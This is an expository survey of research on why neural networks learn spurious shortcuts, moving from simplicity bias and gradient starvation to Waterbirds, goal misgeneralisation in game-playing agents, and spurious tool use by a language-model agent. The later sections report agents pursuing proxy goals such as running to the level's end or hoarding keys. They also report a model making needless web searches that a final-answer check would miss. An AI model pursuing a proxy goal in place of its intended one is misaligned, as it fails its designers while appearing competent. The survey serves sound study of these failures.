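Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied how much information a network retains about a predictive feature it doesn't rely on. They trained networks on images of shapes in various colours and textures, in which two features predicted the label equally well. They then tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. The networks relied on colour over shape, and on shape over texture. In some layers, training partly erased the other feature, making it harder to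 read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The ranking matched how easily the same linear classifier could read the features from an untrained network with random weights. At least part of the preference therefore exists before training, and guessing which feature a network will learn by examining it untrained takes little compute.

### When the easier feature is less reliable

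A network can prefer an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label better, so a modest number of counter-examples may not make it switch. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with 32-digit strings of zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the feature in the first half of the string, while the feature in the second half required an XOR computation. The harder feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easier one when it agreed only 80% of the time.

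Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts are needed to separate the classes. A simple feature needs one cut, between low and high values, while a complex feature needs six because the classes alternate in seven bands. Their data contained one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and many complex ones that could each give 100%. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100%, but networks trained on all the features reached about 95% because they used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features did not change the accuracy of these networks.

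In this experiment, the preference for simplicity made the network less accurate even on new data from the training environment. An ordinary held-out test would show the 5% error rate, but not that a better rule was available.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity, which is how often it points to the correct label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Each example began as two numbers, a core feature with a predictivity of 90% and a shortcut feature with a predictivity of 90% or less. The researchers spread the two numbers over 100 input values and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut, so the researchers measured bias as the network's reliance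 on the shortcut minus that of the ideal classifier.

When both features were 90% predictive, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it did so even when that feature was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the amplified feature. Linear models showed almost no bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to create it.

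The result for linear models is easy to understand. If a feature becomes 64 times as large, a linear model can give it a weight 64 times as small, and the best-fitting rule stays the same. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate condition. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of its class averages from zero, measured in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

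$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu = 1.04$. Under this condition, the less predictive feature dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The condition determines only which feature dominates, and near the threshold the difference between them may be too small to matter.

In images, a large object is more available than a small one. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each as a feature. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a convolutional network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more predictive. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

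### Why the easier feature wins

One explanation is that most settings of a network's weights produce simple rules. Earlier theoretical work that Scimeca and colleagues draw on bounds the probability that random weights produce a rule $f$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of the rule, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. So if two rules both fit the training data, a search through the weights is much more likely to find the simpler one. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* estimates each feature's complexity by the size of the smallest convolutional network that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000, and the convolutional network preferred them in that order.

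This measure is somewhat circular, since it explains which features a convolutional network tends to learn by how easily such a network learns them. Scimeca and colleagues also tested the idea more directly. They took a network that already classified by shape, disturbed its weights, and resumed training on the images in which all the features agreed. After a large enough disturbance, it ended up classifying by colour. A network that started out classifying by colour returned to colour even after large disturbances. Solutions based on colour therefore seem to occupy much more of the space of possible weights than solutions based on shape.

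Another explanation depends on how training proceeds rather than on how many solutions exist. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer learns a simple linear feature within a few steps of gradient descent, while its weights on an equally predictive three-band feature hardly move from their random starting values. By then the network classifies almost every example correctly, so further training changes it little. The proof covers one artificial distribution, but the researchers saw the same behaviour in four standard image networks. They trained these on stacked pictures like those of Murali and colleagues, but with a digit above a car or a truck. Swapping the vehicles did not change the networks' answers.

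Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently produces almost no adjustment. So once the network can classify an example this way from one feature, it learns very little from that example about other features. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this process gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

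A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a linear model has to tell cows from camels. In every training picture of a cow, the grass feature is 3 and the outline feature is 1. For camels they are −3 and −1. The model's score for a cow is $m = 3w_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{outline}}$, and a positive score means "cow". With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent increases each weight by its feature's value for a cow divided by $1+e^{m}$. Camels produce the same adjustments by symmetry.

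| Steps taken | Weight on grass | Weight on outline | Score for a cow | Next addition to outline weight | Outline weight if grass were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.004 | 2.26 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.001 | 4.6 |

The second step adds only 1/75 as much to the outline weight as the first, because grass alone already gives cows a high score. After 100 steps the outline weight is 0.70, compared with 4.6 in a model trained without the grass feature. A cow on sand, where the grass feature is −3, then scores about −5.6, so the model confidently labels it a camel.

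Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a similar result for a small nonlinear network. Suppose every example of a class contains one feature, only 10% also contain a second, and neither feature appears in the other class. When the network reaches 99.99% confidence on examples with the common feature, it is at most 72% confident on an example with only the rare one. They also trained a network on photographs after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the network used brightness, but a preference for simple rules would predict the same outcome, so the experiment does not establish that starvation was the cause.

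*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples, in networks wide enough to behave almost linearly. It also describes a toy problem in which a slight shift of the data points made one feature sufficient on its own, and the network stopped using the other. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual forms of regularisation did not bring the second feature back. Penalising large outputs did, which supports the explanation, since such a penalty stops the network from becoming so confident that its gradients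 vanish.

### When the defining feature predicts perfectly

The cow calculation included no cows on sand. A cow on sand would score −5.6, so the next step would add almost 1 to the outline weight and subtract almost 3 from the grass weight. If the outline always gives the correct label, as it does in most photographs of animals, the most accurate rule doesn't use grass, unlike in the noisy digits of the previous section, where colour carried extra information about the label. Yet networks often keep using the spurious feature even when the training data include a few counter-examples.

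Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why classifiers rely on spurious features, using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the defining feature completely determines the label, a linear rule is enough to classify correctly, and the spurious feature takes only two values. They analysed linear classifiers using the margin, which is the score multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). A large positive margin means a confident correct answer. When a linear rule can separate the classes, long training with the usual loss leads towards the max-margin classifier, which is the linear rule with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

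If every cow had exactly the same outline, the max-margin classifier would ignore the background. Real outlines vary, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more pictures takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection includes more odd cases. A classifier that uses only the outline has to fit all the odd cases. A classifier can instead use the background for the majority of pictures, where it agrees with the label, and the outline only for the few counter-examples. A small group has fewer odd cases, so this mixed rule can need smaller weights overall, including the weight on the background.

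Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the counter-examples by outline, divided by the size needed to classify the whole collection by outline. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to make a correct answer with a margin of 1 wrong. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the same reversal does little harm. $r$ tends to be small when counter-examples are rare.

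A statistical skew can lead a network to rely on a spurious feature even when the geometry does not. At the start of training all examples have about the same loss, so the first step averages over them almost equally. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures, it receives a push of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, nearly as much as a feature that always agrees. The counter-examples later push the other way, but by then the gradients are small. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ units of training time, so halving the share that remains after a thousand units would take about a million.

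To separate this effect from the geometric one, they started with a balanced set of images and added copies of the images whose spurious feature agreed with the label, until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copies add no new odd cases, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the larger set still relied more on the spurious feature.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large margins itself. In their example, the defining feature always equals the label, +1 or −1. The spurious feature is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the spurious feature agreed with the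 label only 10% of the time.

The explanation is that training favours small weights. The defining feature needs a weight of 1 to give an example a margin of 1, but the spurious feature needs only 0.1 because its values are ten times as large. Relying on the spurious feature misclassifies about 100 counter-examples, which the model can correct by memorising their noise. If the weights on the noise inputs are the sum of the counter-examples' noise values, each multiplied by the sign of its label, every counter-example's margin grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the margins of other examples change only by about the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that combining the spurious feature with memorised noise beats the defining feature when the counter-examples are few, the noise inputs many and the spurious feature large enough. The memorised noise doesn't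 help on new counter-examples, and the model got only about 30% of them right.

The model had fewer weights than training examples, so the usual explanation, that the model was too large, does not apply. Puli and colleagues also prove that if every training example must have the same margin, a linear model with fewer weights than examples uses only the defining feature. In this case, the data were sufficient for a model with a different inductive bias to learn the right rule.

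These results seem to conflict with some of the earlier ones. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were almost unbiased, but their data contained no separate noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions, and no linear rule could classify every example correctly. The papers also disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues object that nonlinear networks learn a simple rule with a small margin although a more complex rule would give a larger one. Puli and colleagues object to the preference for large margins, because the linear model can easily obtain one by using the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that classifiers fail under spurious correlations through more than one mechanism, even in the simplest tasks, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

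### What a few counter-examples do: Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the standard image benchmark for imperfect correlations. Each picture shows a bird cut out of a photograph from one collection and placed on a background from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land.

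| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background labels 95% of these pictures correctly. The 240 counter-examples show that it is not the intended rule, and the bird itself always determines the label, apart from any labelling mistakes, so in principle the data identify the defining feature. Standard training (ERM) still does poorly on the rarest kinds of picture. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% accuracy on the minority group for ERM, and 83% for a method that is given each picture's group and minimises the error on the group with the highest error. The pictures evidently contain enough information for a network to do much better than ERM does.

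Average accuracy hides the problem because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures. If the test pictures have the same proportions, getting 40% of this group wrong lowers average accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model classifies least well. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the groups are less balanced in training than in the test set, so average accuracy on the test set also differs from average accuracy at the training proportions.

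Using the background can even be the right choice if only average error matters. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on new data from the training distribution. When a model has too little data to learn the defining feature exactly, the spurious one gives it useful extra information. Using the background is the wrong choice when the measure is worst-group accuracy, which gives the rarest group as much weight as the most common one.

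Larger models can widen the gap. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that enlarging a network far beyond the size needed to fit its training data can raise the error on minority groups while lowering the average error. They argue that training favours rules that require memorising fewer examples. A network that uses the background has to memorise only the exceptions, which a large network can do easily. When they discarded pictures from the majority groups until the groups were more even, minority error fell. Keeping all the data and giving the minority pictures extra weight did not work for these large models, probably because a network learns little more from a picture it has already memorised, whatever the picture's weight.

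Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds images to test whether classifiers rely on the background more than its predictivity justifies. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell steeply, much more than it would for an ideal classifier. It partly recovered when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. So the background's influence depends on its size and colour as well as on how often it agrees with the label.

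Correlation had a less gradual effect when Hermann and Lampinen made one planted feature perfectly predictive and varied its correlation with another. Over most of the range, the other feature was about as readable as in an untrained network, or less so. It became slightly more readable only when the two matched 90% of the time.

Training on one kind of counter-example does not necessarily prepare a model for other kinds. For example, a model can learn to recognise ducks on land without learning to recognise gulls there. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped for most of the existing methods it compared. One of them, PDE, had slightly outperformed the study's own method on the original test, but its worst-group accuracy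 fell by about 34.7% after the change.

### When only the random seed changes

These experiments all test for a preference that networks share, but chance can also affect which rule a particular network learns. A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models that differed only in their seed. The models in each group scored almost the same on held-out data. Their scores varied far more on stress tests, which change the inputs in ways that matter in practice.

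D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, fifty image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs varied much more on pixelated ones. Models that graded eye disease from retinal photographs differed in how well they handled pictures from a type of camera not used in training. Choosing the model with the best held-out score is then almost the same as choosing at random for performance under such new conditions.

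Whether different runs learn the same feature first probably depends on how much the competing features differ in difficulty. Scimeca and colleagues found stable rankings over ten runs. Colour is so much easier than orientation that every run learns it first, whereas natural photographs offer many features of similar difficulty. Hermann and Lampinen's measurements are consistent with this. They compared how networks from different runs represent the same images, using a correlation that is 1 when the two patterns match exactly. It averaged 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for networks trained to recognise texture, which is harder. Stress tests can show that models differ, but they don't identify which features are responsible.

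### Natural images and current vision models

Experiments with planted features show what a network does with the features it is given, but not which spurious features a natural collection contains, how closely those follow the label, or how easy they are to extract. The ranking of features may also differ in natural images. Networks favoured shape over texture in Hermann and Lampinen's drawings, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify mostly by texture. The drawn textures were small abstract patterns, while fur, feathers and scales cover whole animals and are strong clues to the species. A network that relies on texture may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

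A researcher who plants two features in a dataset also knows which features a network could learn from it. For natural images, nobody has a complete list, as the unlabelled feature in the face photographs showed. Waterbirds is only partly natural, because its makers chose the backgrounds and how often each would occur.

Most of these experiments used networks that are now several years old and were trained on small, purpose-made datasets. Recent vision models are first trained on enormous collections of images, often with text. These collections vary far more, so they should contain counterexamples to many of the coincidences that hold in a smaller dataset. However, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) again describes neural networks as more biased towards texture than people are. The researchers made 120,000 images of objects with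 substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints, because earlier tests had concentrated on outlines and neglected the shape information in shading and internal contours.

A model that prefers texture to shape may still be able to use shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measures that ability directly, using pairs of pictures made from the same small patches, arranged to depict a different object in each. The pictures differ only in how the patches are arranged. A model gets credit only if it names both objects, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

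Scores varied widely across the 86 models tested, and the best came from transformers trained on either unlabeled images or images paired with text. BagNet, a model that sees only small patches, scored at chance, so local details at the edges of the patches did not reveal the answer. How a model is trained therefore seems to strongly affect whether it can use global shape. The test does not measure how much a model will rely on shape when texture or background is easier to use.

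*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looks for spurious features that large models have picked up on their own from training on broad collections of pictures and text. These models answer questions about images. The researchers began with questions about real images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. People and models sorted through these errors, and the researchers generated altered versions of the images to check whether a spurious feature had caused each mistake. They identified 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364 multiple-choice questions.

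The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers selected cases that had already misled a strong model, so this figure doesn't estimate how often such models go wrong in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark still shows that broad training had left many spurious associations in place, and that other models share a good number of GPT-4o's.

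Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 78.4%. This is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case synthetic images that emphasised the spurious features. Accuracy also improved on kinds of spurious correlation that the fine-tuning had not included, so the models appear to have learned something more general than a list of features to ignore, perhaps to take more account of the whole image. But the fine-tuning examples came from the same source as the test questions, so the tests did not cover mistakes that GPT-4o does not make or that the researchers did not recognise as shortcuts.

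## Agents trained where the intended goal and a proxy goal coincide

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a setting such as a game and receives a numerical reward when it does what the designer wants. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to make actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent that relies on a spurious feature may keep acting skilfully but towards the wrong goal, whereas a classifier that does so gives wrong answers.

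### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain how AI systems can develop unintended goals.

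The agent had trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, so it could still avoid enemies and obstacles in levels it had never seen. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so in that respect the 100,000 levels were a single environment. The agent could not have learned from more levels of the same kind whether the reward was for the coin or for reaching the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a pool of about 100 million levels, and that agent also ran to the end.

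Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but earns little reward because it pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a different problem, a failure of capability. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

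Let $p_{\text{agt}}$ be the probability of the agent's path if it pursues some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals with weights $\eta(R)$. Let $p_{\text{dev}}$ be the path's probability if the agent follows some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent gets low reward and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a direct path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games. For CoinRun, the judgement that the agent is pursuing a goal is based on watching its behaviour.

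Several proxy goals could produce the same behaviour, such as moving right or reaching the wall behind the coin. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Besides its policy, the agent had a critic, which estimated future reward during training and guided the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic, trained together on the same levels as parts of one network, had therefore learned different proxies.

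It is less clear whether the agent noticed the coin at all. When Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward, so it probably collected coins only by bumping into them on its way. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they calculated an agent that could not see it would. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal state of a CoinRun agent and concluded that the agent does not seem to represent the coin at all. This resembles Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can partly erase a predictive feature that a network does not rely on.

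### Cheese, gems and keys

In another game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In another experiment, position could not serve as a proxy because the agent's goal, a yellow diagonal line, was in a random place each time. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its original goal. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to it. The reward function was correct throughout training, but the object it rewarded was always both yellow and a line. The agent therefore misgeneralised only if the designer wanted it to reach lines rather than yellow things.

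Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects in new mazes. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. However, the objects differed from those in the earlier test, and the strength of the preference depended on the particular feature, with the cross shape carrying over most strongly and the colour black least. It would therefore be unsafe to conclude that agents generally prefer either colour or shape.

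The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. These predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Training did not reward consistency between objects that the agents had never had to choose between.

In the coin and cheese games, the proxy agreed perfectly with the intended goal. In keys and chests, another game in the study by Langosco and colleagues, the proxy of collecting keys matched the intended goal of opening chests only imperfectly. The agent spends one key on each chest it opens and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent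 still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

An agent that collected keys but never opened chests would have earned nothing in training, so the agent had some evidence that collecting keys was not the whole goal. It learned to gather as many keys as possible and visit chests along the way, which worked well while keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such proxies because they achieve them more often than the intended goal.

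### Adding counter-examples

In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test levels when 2% of the training levels were counter-examples with randomly placed coins, and a larger share improved the result further. Standard training on Waterbirds still does poorly on the rarest group, even though 5% of the training pictures are counter-examples.

The maze agent improved more slowly. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere in it.

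Shah, Varma and colleagues tried a similar change in CoinRun, spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. This was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level, including well outside the range of positions it had trained on.

One likely reason for the difference is how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the wrong goal. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may miss the whole reward. A mouse that goes to the corner when the cheese is two squares away loses little time and can still find the cheese from there. A counter-example helps only to the extent that the agent loses reward by pursuing the proxy in it.

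A proxy can also work nearly as well as the intended goal even when training includes situations where the two differ. Shah, Varma and colleagues built a small game in which an agent gains reward by eating apples and loses it when monsters catch it. Shields give no reward but destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was usually sensible. When these agents played 200-step games, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the later stage without monsters, and they behaved almost the same as agents trained on 200-step games.

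### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when counter-examples are too rare to rule out a proxy goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return (total reward) by more than some amount $C$. If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

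Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing and the rest non-distinguishing, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then one of the policies that training could return pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. If a share $\beta$ of the levels are distinguishing there, this policy falls short of the best true return by more than $\beta C$.

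A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. For example, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, it can come within 0.01 of a perfect score. If all the levels in deployment are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.9, it then loses more than 0.9. The theorem does not predict that training will find this policy, because that depends on inductive bias, as it does for classifiers.

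Their proposed remedy is to change what training optimises. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return $V$ in that level and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret, which is the gap between how well it does on a level and how well it could have done. An adversary chooses the levels where this gap is largest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

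Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return after deployment, whatever mix of levels occurs there. In their basic setting the agent observes the whole level, so a single policy can be best in every level, with zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level and in any mixture of levels. This holds however rare a level was in training, provided that the adversary can find it.

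The experiments used three games in which a mouse moves around a grid. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner; in another, it was usually on a dish; the third was a version of keys and chests. Standard training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralisation until the intended goal and the proxy goal differed in about 10% of levels in the corner game and in keys and chests. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these figures suggest that the proportion needed varies from game to game.

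Regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the corner game, all of them avoided misgeneralisation when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and randomly edits them. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

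Nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated level, so the practical versions estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved there. This estimate worked badly in keys and chests, where an agent seldom gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce. ACCEL did worse than standard training in that environment.

The approach assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralisation, but only if its edits could create them, which in the corner game means moving the cheese. In that case, whoever wrote the editing rules supplies the missing evidence. As for the reward, a game's code awards the same points wherever the cheese is, but a designer who never considered an unusual situation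 may have written a reward that is wrong for it.

If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as letting the agent ask for help. Trinh and colleagues studied agents that could ask a supervisor in unfamiliar situations. Their finding about the coin suggests this could be difficult, because an agent whose internal state does not register the coin has little basis for detecting that the coin has moved.

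### Tool use triggered by irrelevant cues

A language-model agent can learn a similar shortcut about which tool to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one kind. For example, they added a line resembling a web-index reference to every factual question but to no mathematics problem. The cue had no bearing on whether a search was necessary.

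They then gave the trained models mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often the models searched the web, as a percentage. DeepMath supplied the mathematics problems used in training, and GSM8K is a separate set of word problems.

| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
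| Web-index reference | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |

A check of final answers could easily miss this. On GSM8K, the web-index cue increased searches by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The model could make a useless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem.

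Cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect when the researchers added them to the mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had not learned to use Python well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on mathematics. They also swapped the cues to test whether the wording was responsible instead. Programming cues attached to factual questions increased searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points, and search cues attached to mathematics problems did not noticeably increase the use of Python. Both the learned skill and a plausible connection between cue and tool therefore seem to matter. The role of skill is still a hypothesis, because the researchers compared only two skills.

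Weakening the correlation reduced the effect. For the answer-tag cue on DeepMath, searches increased by 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Counter-examples thus had to be far more common than in CoinRun to eliminate the effect. This may be because a needless search often did not reduce the model's reward. In those cases, a mathematics problem with the cue is what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a non-distinguishing level, because a policy that searches whenever it sees the cue can still get full reward.

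Yang and colleagues therefore changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. Searches on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not fall. However, they report accuracy under this reward only for mathematics, where a model that had simply learned to search less on all problems would also do well. The experiments used one model, one run per condition and only 30 training steps, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% may not hold elsewhere.

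### Correlations that the agent creates

The designers of these experiments put the correlations into the training data, but an agent can also create one by always behaving the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their main example, an agent at the start of a T-shaped maze sees a green or a purple signal. The color indicates which of two goals at the far end gives a reward of +1, and the other goal gives −1. The signal appears only at the start, so the agent apparently has to remember it.

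Once the agent has found a good route to each goal, it no longer needs to remember. It takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, so its location alone tells it where to go. Location now predicts the correct goal perfectly, but only because of the agent's own habits. Suau and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, which stands for setting a variable by intervention. If $L$ is the agent's location, its usual behaviour gives

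$$R(L = \text{green goal}) = +1, \qquad R(\mathrm{do}(L = \text{green goal})) = \pm 1$$

When the agent reaches the green goal by its usual route, the signal must have been green, but if something else puts it there, the signal could have been either colour.

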